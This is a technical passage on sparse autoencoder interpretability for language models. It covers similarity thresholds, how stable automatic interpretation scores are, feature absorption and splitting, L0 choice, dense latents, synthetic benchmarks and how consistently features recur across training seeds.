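A researcher can test the two readings by writing a second description from weak examples only and checking whether it predicts other weak examples better than the first description. If it does, the weak activations have their own meaning, which may be broader than that of the strong examples or unrelated to it. If neither description predicts the other weak examples, the weak activations may be noise, or the language model may have failed to describe the pattern.

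Some SAEs have few borderline activations. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured activation strengths at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, using a JumpReLU SAE with about 22 active latents per text. The median active latent fired at 1.67 times its trained threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of it. An SAE like this has already removed many of the weak activations, including any from texts that do have the feature.

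### How automatic interpretation works

Researchers can't read thousands of groups by hand, so they use language models to describe and score them. The pipeline built by Paulo and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large corpus and record where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 latents per layer for Gemma-2-9B, on average 30% of the latents were active no more than 200 times and 15% were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%.
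2. Choose examples and have a language model describe what they have in common. Llama 3.1 70B saw 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.
3. Draw other excerpts on which the latent is active (positives) and excerpts on which it isn't (negatives).
4. Give a second language model the description and score its predictions. In detection scoring, it decides which excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the right ones. In simulation, it predicts the strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.

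A threshold affects the first three steps. In step 1, it separates active samples from inactive ones. In step 2, the researcher decides how far down the ranking to go for examples. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways to choose these examples. Using only the strongest examples gave narrow descriptions. Random sampling gave descriptions that covered more of the range but sometimes fitted the strongest examples less well. Taking examples from every tenth of the range sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be useful.

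In step 3, the score depends on how far down the ranking the positives come from and how hard the negatives are to distinguish from them. Van der Ben and colleagues tested detection with the ten strongest texts as positives and ten random inactive texts as negatives. Lowering the threshold barely affects this score because the ten strongest texts stay the same. In the invented corpus with 1,000 true cases, lowering it from 0.30 to 0.10 reduces precision from 100% to 30% but doesn't change the ten strongest samples.

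Random negatives are also easy to tell apart from the group. In that corpus, only 2.2% of the samples below a threshold of 0.15 have a cosine between 0.10 and 0.15, so a set of ten random negatives has about an 80% chance of containing none of these near misses. A description like "anything with numbers" could therefore score well even if the group contains only dates.

Paulo and colleagues argue that a good description should distinguish active from inactive excerpts, because a typical latent is active on less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. As with the rare features discussed earlier, a balanced test, which uses equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, greatly overstates precision. A description that accepts 95% of active excerpts and 5% of inactive ones has 95% precision in a balanced test, but only about 0.2% if 0.01% of all excerpts are active.

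Detection can show that a description doesn't fit some samples in the group, but it can't show that the group leaves out samples with the feature.

### How much the scores vary

A small difference in interpretability between two thresholds may come from the choice of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with about 250 latents from each of two models. They varied four parts of the pipeline one at a time: the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. To vary the draw, they took ten texts at random from a latent's 100 strongest, wrote and scored a new description, and did this five times.

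They then calculated how consistently individual latents kept their scores, using the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance of one latent's scores across conditions. An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means that a latent's score under one condition tells us almost nothing about its score under another. For Pythia-160M the results were:

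| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Purity measures whether texts that match the description have higher strengths than texts that don't. Van der Ben and colleagues follow a convention that treats values below 0.5 as poor, so by that standard no score was reliable across draws or corpora. Rewording a description had little effect except in fuzzing. This result may be too favourable, because the same model wrote the rewordings and scored them.

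The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues treat these shares as approximate, since they didn't test every combination of conditions and used one layer per model and one scoring model. Some differences between corpora are expected, because a latent for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the ten best latents by simulation score on the Pile overlapped less than chance would predict with the ten best on C4, another general collection of web text.

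Average scores were steadier, with mean detection on Pythia-160M ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. An average over many groups can therefore show whether a stricter threshold helps in general, but a single draw is not enough to tell whether it helped a particular group.

Averaging several draws makes individual scores more reliable. If errors in different draws are independent, the average of $n$ draws has a reliability of

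$$\frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the ICC for one draw. For detection, with $r = 0.18$, five draws give about 0.52 and 14 draws give 0.75. For simulation, where $r$ is about zero, the formula offers no number of draws that would be enough.

The pipeline also selected examples more strictly for latents that were active in more texts. The 100 strongest texts are the top 2% for a latent active in 5,000 texts, but they include even the weakest for a latent active in only 100. Some of the differences between latents may therefore come from this difference in selection.

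### Descriptions across languages and rewordings

A description can fit a latent's strongest examples and still overstate what the latent detects. Karne tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting between the two is mechanical, so the same sentence can be written in either script with its words unchanged.

Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and recorded which latents of Gemma-3-27B were active on the last token of each. He kept latents that were active on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose descriptions referred to meaning rather than to a language or writing style. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a latent is inactive on another version of the same sentence:

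| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed more than a third of the Cyrillic sentences but only 7.3% of the reworded English ones. One latent, which the pipeline described as "political leaders", was active on a sentence about Hu and developing countries in every language except Serbian in Cyrillic. In a manual check of a sample of the latents that missed cases, most descriptions were accurate for the strongest examples.

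The gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat overstated, because Karne selected latents that were active in English and Russian. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since neither was used to select the latents. At layer 53, there were 35% more missed cases in Cyrillic than in Latin script, or 36% more with descriptions from a second language model. Karne suggests that the latents work less well on forms of text that were rare in training, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

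In each miss, a latent's score was below its JumpReLU threshold, but the miss rate doesn't show how far below. If most of the missed scores are just under the threshold, lowering it would recover them but reduce precision somewhat. If they are near zero, the researcher needs another latent or direction for Cyrillic text. Plotting the pre-activation scores of translated sentences would distinguish the two cases. A cosine threshold calibrated only on English samples could have the same problem, which the translated sentences would also reveal.

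### Comparing groups selected at different depths

In a 2026 comparison using activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, k-means clusters looked much more coherent than SAE latents. In each of 500 trials per method, a language model was given the 20 top excerpts from one group and a decoy set with one excerpt from each of 20 other groups, and had to identify which set came from a single group. It was right about 97% of the time for k-means clusters and about 79% of the time for latents, where guessing would give 50%. Sampling error is below two percentage points for each method, too small to explain the gap.

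However, the excerpts came from very different depths:

| | Groups | Average candidates per group | Share covered by the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest clustering | 64 | 161,000 | 0.01% |
| Finest clustering | 2,048 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| SAE | 65,536 | 39 | 51% |

For each cluster, the judge saw only the most typical members, but for an average latent it saw about half of the active examples, including many weak ones. The 18-point gap could therefore come from the grouping method, the stricter selection of cluster members, or both.

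From the coarsest clustering to the finest, the top 20's share of a cluster rose from 0.01% to 0.4%, yet accuracy rose slightly. This shows that a moderate loss of strictness needn't lower accuracy, but the clusters also became narrower, and no test came close to the 51% depth used for the latents.

The clustering and the test also ranked examples differently. The clustering used centred activations of equal length, so ranking a cluster's members by distance from its centre gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity to it. The test ranked a latent's examples by strength, which also depends on the length of the activation.

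A cluster can also be highly coherent but have low coverage. Several of the finest-grained clusters contained the word "in": one after verbs, one in medical texts and one at the start of sentences. A judge can easily tell that 20 excerpts all have "in" marked, but a researcher who wants every "in" would have to find and merge all these clusters.

The simplest correction is to draw 20 random excerpts from the top half of each cluster and repeat the test. Selecting the latents' examples as strictly as those of the coarsest clusters would take about 4,000 times as much text, because the top 20 would have to be 0.01% of a latent's active examples.

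### Sampling from every similarity band

A fair test of a threshold samples from the whole range of similarities, including samples that the threshold rejects. It can be done in five steps:

1. Rank every sample in the corpus by one score. Use cosine throughout if the threshold is on cosine, and activation strength throughout if it is on strength.
2. Divide the range into bands, with at least one band just below the threshold.
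3. Draw samples at random from each band. Use some to write the description and keep the others for testing.
4. Mix the test samples with known hard negatives, such as version numbers for a date feature, and have a judge label them without seeing their scores.
5. Multiply the share of true cases in each band by the size of the band, and add up the results to estimate precision and coverage.

In step 4, the judge should use a definition of the feature that doesn't depend on the strongest examples. If the definition is "full calendar dates", the judge will mark "next Tuesday" as false wherever it appears, and coverage will look better than it is.

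The invented corpus, with 1,000 true cases among 100,000 samples, has these bands:

| Cosine | Samples | True cases | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.30 | 266 | 266 | 100% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 471 | 468 | 99% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 291 | 160 | 55% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 2,194 | 76 | 3% |
| Below 0.10 | 96,778 | 30 | 0.03% |

Samples with a cosine similarity between 0.20 and 0.30 share the feature almost as often as those in the band above, but only about half of those between 0.15 and 0.20 do. A test based on the top 20 samples would not show either result.

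Measuring coverage requires many labels from the lowest band. If the judge labels 50 samples from it and finds no true cases, the true share could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). In a band of 96,778 samples, that would be about 5,600 missed cases, more than five times the actual number in the whole corpus. To show that the band contains fewer than about 100 true cases, the judge would have to label around 2,900 samples and find none. A researcher who can't label that many can report coverage only for samples above 0.10 and state this restriction. In this corpus, a threshold of 0.15 retrieves 894 of the 970 true cases above 0.10, or 92%, compared with 89% of all true cases.

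To compare two grouping methods, researchers should run both on the same corpus and take random samples from the same percentile range of each group. They should also report group sizes, because the top half of a group with 39 members contains far less text than the top half of one with 161,000.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the corpus, the way examples were selected, the number of draws, the describing model and at least one measure of stability. They suggest caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the best groups in different draws is less than twice what chance would give. A report on a threshold should also include its coverage, because a detection score of 0.90 could describe a threshold of 0.30 that finds 27% of the true cases or one of 0.20 that finds 73%.

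## Samples that dictionary features miss or wrongly include

Some errors in a retrieved set come from the SAE's dictionary, and changing the threshold doesn't fix them. For example, a latent can be inactive on samples that have its feature, or it can respond to a word that merely tends to occur with the feature. The researcher then needs a different direction, a combination of latents or another SAE.

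### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined a latent for Gemma-2-2B that is active on most tokens beginning with S. It detects these tokens with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell, and a second latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants is active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has taken over the general feature.

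The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit directions for "starts with S" and "short". The token "sand" then has the activation $s$ (ignoring its other features), and "short" has $s + t$. If the SAE has one latent for each direction, two latents must be active on "short". If the "short" latent's decoder vector points along $s + t$ instead, that latent alone can reconstruct the token perfectly. The reconstruction error stays the same, and one fewer latent is active on "short". A penalty on the latents' total strength also falls, from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ with unit decoder vectors. Shi and colleagues state the result for any feature that occurs only with a more general one.

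To save that cost, the general latent has to be inactive on "short". An encoder vector of $s - t$ achieves this:

| Token | Activation | Score of the general latent | Cosine with $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | $s$ | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | $s + t$ | 0 | 0.71 |
| A token with neither feature | 0 along both | 0 | 0 |

The general latent gives "short" the same score as a token unrelated to S, so lowering the threshold far enough to include "short" would also include unrelated tokens.

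Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one), the general feature's latent kept the correct decoder vector but did not activate when the specific feature was present.

In the retrieved set, absorption looks like high precision with particular words missing, which a description written from the strongest examples wouldn't reveal.

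### Measuring absorption and recovering the missing samples

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and found the latents that best predict it. They then took tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents. For each token, they estimated how much removing each active latent would hurt the model's ability to name the first letter. They counted the token as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its cosine with the probe direction was above 0.025. The effect on the model's answer is stronger evidence than the cosine, because the 0.025 threshold is barely above the chance spread of 0.021 for Gemma-2-2B.

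The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe correctly identified. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate reached about 0.35. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent is only weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has copied the letter information to another token.

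Comparing the raw activation with the probe direction can recover absorbed samples, because absorption changes the SAE's latents and not the model's activation. The activation on "short" still contains the direction $s$, as the last column of the table shows. In Gemma-2-2B, the "short" latent's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the general latent normally does on S words, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect on the spelling task.

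By definition, the probe finds every token that this measure counts as absorbed, but it can miss others and it needs labels. Without labels, a researcher could try using cosine similarity with the general latent's decoder vector, which remained correct in the artificial experiment. The results would need checking, because that vector's cosine similarity with the probe direction is only about 0.6 in the Gemma example.

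Changing how the SAE is trained can also help. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, that group reconstructs the activation for "short" less accurately when the "starts with S" latent is silent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites experiments on artificial data in which nested dictionaries reduced absorption.

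A strong penalty can also cause the opposite error, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026), which calls this absorption too, considers a concept such as fruit with several more specific features active at once. Suppose one fruit latent leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2$ for each of $k$ specific features, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. The fruit latent then costs $k\alpha^2 + \lambda$ in total, while $k$ separate latents cost $k\lambda$. The fruit latent is cheaper when

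$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three features with $\alpha = 0.5$, this happens above $\lambda = 0.375$. Using such a latent to search for apples would also return bananas and pears, so the researcher would need an SAE with a lower penalty to separate them.

### Splitting

A concept can also be split among several latents, each retrieving only some of its samples. In one SAE for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens beginning with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Neither latent is wrong, and a researcher might prefer to have them separate, but using only one to find words beginning with L would miss those that begin with the other case.

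A k-sparse probe can detect feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues add one latent at a time to the probe and count a split when F1 rises by more than 0.03. F1 rose sharply from one latent to two for the letter L but barely changed for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a special case of splitting, in which one part is "everything that the other latents don't cover". A split pair like "l" and "L" is easy to find and combine, but an absorbed feature may be scattered over many latents for single words.

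The obvious remedy for splitting is to take the union, which retrieves a sample if any of the latents is active. In this invented example, 1,000 tokens in a corpus belong to dates, and no token activates more than one of the four latents:

| Latent added | New true cases | New false cases | Precision of the union | Coverage of the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | 500 | 10 | 98% | 50% |
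| Weekdays | 250 | 30 | 95% | 75% |
| Four-digit numbers | 150 | 200 | 79% | 90% |
| "Next" and "last" | 50 | 600 | 53% | 95% |

Each latent increases coverage, but the later ones add many false cases. By the earlier rule for weighing errors, if false and missed cases are equally bad, a latent is worth including only if more than half of the samples it adds are true. Only 43% of the tokens from the third latent are dates, so the researcher should stop after the weekday latent. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false one, the share only has to be more than a third, and the third latent is worth including.

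Taking the union of two latents' samples lowers precision without adding coverage if the latents retrieve the same true cases but different false ones. A probe on the selected latents can do better than a union because it can give the "next" latent a small weight that matters only when another latent is active. How a concept splits across latents can depend on the training run's random seed, so a list of latents to combine applies only to the SAE it was made for.

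### Too few or too many active latents

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Researchers usually choose it to balance sparsity against accurate reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that a wrong L0 also produces wrong features.

Its simplest experiment has five perpendicular features, of which two are active on an average sample. One feature, A, tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learns all five directions correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquire a component of A, even when training starts from the correct solution. If A tends not to occur with the others, they acquire a negative component of A instead.

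The SAE mixes features because this improves reconstruction. In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 features were active on average, but the SAE could use only five latents. Every latent mixed features, and the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features and the same limit. When L0 was too high, at 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. Low reconstruction error at a given L0 therefore doesn't guarantee that the directions are correct.

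A direction that mixes two features retrieves the wrong samples. Suppose a date latent's decoder vector is 0.9 times the date direction plus 0.44 times a perpendicular numeral direction. A bare numeral has a cosine of 0.44 with this vector. A date that occurs with eight other equally strong features, none of them numerals, has a cosine of only $0.9/\sqrt{9} = 0.30$, so any threshold low enough to include the date also includes the numeral.

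*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a test that needs no labels. For each token, the researcher takes the inner product of the centred activation with every decoder vector. Most features are absent from any given token, so most of these values should be close to zero. If the latents mix features, more of the values will be large. The researcher then picks a value far down the ranking, such as the 16,000th highest of 32,768, and repeats this for SAEs with different L0. In the artificial data, this value was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

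In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the value rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probing also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this standard. The test is less reliable at high L0, because the value doesn't always rise again.

The best L0 may differ between features. At an L0 of 750, the decoder projections suggested that some latents had become cleaner while others mixed more features. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, F1 peaked at an L0 of only 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though this varied between letters. Raising L0 increased coverage but reduced precision. A researcher with several published SAEs to choose from should therefore compare them on labelled samples of the feature, including some SAEs with an L0 near 200.

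### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some latents are active on a tenth to a half of all tokens. In a corpus of 100,000 tokens, such a latent retrieves at least 10,000, often with no obvious pattern. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and presents evidence against discarding dense latents as training errors.

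Researchers removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore depend on something in the model's activations, although the experiment doesn't show that each of them has a clear meaning.

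Sun and colleagues then identified what some of these latents represent. Some track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others affect which letter the next token begins with. For one latent, active on 16% of tokens, 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most begin with R. The text on which it is active may look unrelated, because the pattern is in the output tokens whose probability it changes.

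Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors, so each pair represents a single line. A position feature, for example, has a value on every token, but the SAE splits that range at zero. For their position analysis, Sun and colleagues used the projection of the activation onto the decoder vector instead of the latent's thresholded output. The projection keeps the sign and the values that the threshold would set to zero. A researcher can rank tokens by this projection or divide its range into intervals, instead of classifying each token as having the feature or not.

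Choosing samples by a similarity threshold doesn't work for latents whose meaning changes from text to text. One pair of latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues increased such latents while the model was writing and asked a language model to judge which of the pair's examples the result resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. If the meaning of these latents does change between texts, a list of samples from the whole corpus has no common topic at any threshold, so researchers should compare samples only within one text.

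### Error rates when the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell how often latents make these errors. *SynthSAEBench* avoids the problem by generating activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. An average sample has about 34 active features. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features belong to hierarchies in which a more specific feature can be active only when its parent is.

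The benchmark trains SAEs with 4,096 latents, matches each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder vector, and measures how well the latent's activity predicts that feature. Among the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88. Linear probes outperformed them, with an average precision of 0.980 and coverage of 0.968. Raising L0 increased the latents' coverage but reduced their precision, as in the first-letter experiments.

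These averages include only features that were matched to a latent. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. A researcher looking for one of these features may find only a latent for something related.

Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE had learned the features. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what is left of the activation, reconstructed best but had poor F1. When the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed better but their F1 fell, which suggests that they used the overlaps to fit activations without learning the features.

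Results from artificial data depend heavily on how the data is made. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were more common than others, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered 7 to 9% of them, nearly all among the most common. TopK SAEs recovered 43%, and almost 100% when all features were equally common. Matryoshka SAEs were among the worst in this benchmark, although they were the best in the other one.

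*SynthSAEBench* treats its results as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails when every feature is a straight direction probably won't do better on a real model, but one that passes may still fail there, because real features can form circles or have structure that nobody has thought to simulate. The number, frequency and overlap of real features are also unknown. The benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models, including the trade-off between precision and coverage, which is likely to carry over to real models. However, an F1 of 0.88 on the benchmark is not an estimate of the error rate in Gemma or Llama.

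### Surface cues

A latent can separate two sets of texts very well without representing the difference the researcher has in mind. For example, words like "wait" and "let" are more common in written-out reasoning than in ordinary text, so a latent for "wait" can look like a latent for reasoning. Latents that mainly respond to long activation vectors can also mislead in this way.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why sparsity favours such cues. Suppose that reasoning texts share a cue of strength 1 along one direction. Suppose also that the rest of the reasoning content has a length of about 1 but is spread over 100 perpendicular directions that vary with the wording, so each has a typical strength of 0.1. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ on total strength, the best sparse code sets every value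 below $\lambda/2 = 0.2$ to zero and reduces the others by 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while about 95% of the other values become zero.

Ma and colleagues tested latents in several Gemma and Llama-based models. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. When they inserted a few of each latent's most strongly activating tokens into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active.

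That range includes small effects, which are easier to find by chance because Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its strongest result across several ways of inserting tokens. In their main results, 23 to 66% of the latents showed a large effect.

Ma and colleagues used a language model to examine 248 of the remaining latents. The model proposed what each latent detected and wrote counterexamples, which were either ordinary texts that activated the latent or reworded reasoning texts that failed to activate it. None of the 248 met their standard for a reasoning feature. The standard is strict, and a search of up to ten rounds might also find counterexamples for many latents with accepted descriptions. They also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many latents, which a test of single latents would miss.

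To check a retrieved set, a researcher can insert the suspected cue into texts without the feature and rewrite texts with the feature to remove the cue. If the latent responds to the cue rather than the feature, changing the threshold won't help. A probe trained on the original texts won't help either, because it can learn the same cue. The training samples need to include some texts with only the cue and some with only the feature.

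### SAEs trained on random models

Even a readable latent may reflect only the input text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, latents from the random and trained models had similar interpretability scores, though the gap was larger in the smallest models.

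A language model with random weights still gives each word a consistent vector, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a latent for the word "short", and a description of that latent can predict its activity very well. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores for such predictions fell close to chance.

In random models, latents tended to activate on only one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models, latents in later layers activated on more tokens, as one would expect from more abstract features.

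The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues gave a similar result, with an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. These controls show that a high average score isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found learned features, but not that any particular latent is meaningless. Lamsiyah and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the scores.

For a single retrieved set, counting distinct tokens is a quick first check. If 95% of the samples are the same word, the researcher could have found them with a text search. If the tokens vary, she can run the same texts through a randomly initialised copy of the model, train an SAE on its activations and see whether any latent retrieves the same samples equally well. If one does, the set is not evidence of anything the model learned in training, although it may still correctly list samples with the feature.

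## Matching features between dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents if they start from different random weights. To find out whether a latent recurs, researchers compare its decoder vector with those of a second SAE. They count two latents as the same feature if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Matching latents may still retrieve different texts.

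### Nearest match and one-to-one matching

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one SAE has no special connection to latent 500 in another. Nearest matching pairs each latent of SAE A with the latent of SAE B that has the highest cosine similarity to it, and several latents of A can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent its own partner. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. The two rules can disagree, as with these invented cosines:

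| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Under nearest matching, A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and both pass a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching picks the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.10, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.40. A1 is therefore matched to B2 and fails the threshold with a cosine of 0.60, even though it is very close to B1.

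Such conflicts seem to be rare in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, applied both rules to the same SAEs, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%. Nearest matching also takes much less compute, but its result can depend on the direction of the comparison. In the table, both latents of A have a match above 0.7 in B, but B2 has none in A.

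### Where 0.7 comes from

An early source for the 0.7 threshold is *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a blog post by Bussmann and Leask on what a larger SAE learns that a smaller one doesn't. They added the latents of a 1,536-latent GPT-2 SAE one at a time to a 768-latent SAE and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 657 latents with no cosine above 0.7 to any latent in the smaller SAE, 628 (96%) improved it. Of the other 879, 598 (68%) made it worse, presumably because the smaller SAE already represented their content.

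Bussmann and Leask describe the cosine-similarity threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary and give two reasons for it. Around this value, most latents change from improving the reconstruction to harming it. The threshold is also close to $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.707$, above which more than half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Neither reason concerns whether two latents select the same samples. The 0.7 threshold also didn't carry over to other SAEs. The later paper on this work, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, uses 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for publicly released SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Most studies of random seeds have still kept 0.7.

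The threshold is far stricter than necessary to rule out chance matches. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 other random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.14. A threshold of 0.3 would also rule out such matches, but it would accept pairs in which one direction accounts for only 9% of the other's squared length.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed. They then matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, one to one. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

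By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The cosine similarities formed two groups, one high and one low. In a larger test, with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Such a latent can still be useful for retrieving samples, but a researcher who trains another SAE may not find it again.

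Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. For latent $i$ of one SAE, the reappearance rate is the share of the $N = 95$ other SAEs that contain a match:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \geq \theta\Big\}$$

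Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector, $d_j^{(k)}$ are the decoder vectors of SAE $k$, and $\theta$ is 0.7. The average rate was about 0.75, so a typical second run contained matches for about three quarters of the latents. This rate is not directly comparable with the 42% found by Paulo and Belrose, who used a different model and also required the encoder vectors to match.

Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent has a match in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most four. The shares differed between SAE types with similar numbers of active latents:

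| SAE type | Active latents per token | Unstable | Stable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 2.8% | 71.6% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 9.7% | 52.3% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 89.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE for several numbers of active latents at once. In this table, the SAE types with more stable latents reconstruct activations less well.

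When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the matching threshold, the stable share of latents fell and the unstable share grew for every type of SAE they compared. The order of the types stayed the same, with ReLU the most stable, then JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK, which were almost identical. The finding that ReLU latents recur more often than TopK latents therefore doesn't depend on setting the threshold at 0.7. Because the percentages do change with the threshold, a figure such as "52% of latents are stable" should always come with the threshold used.

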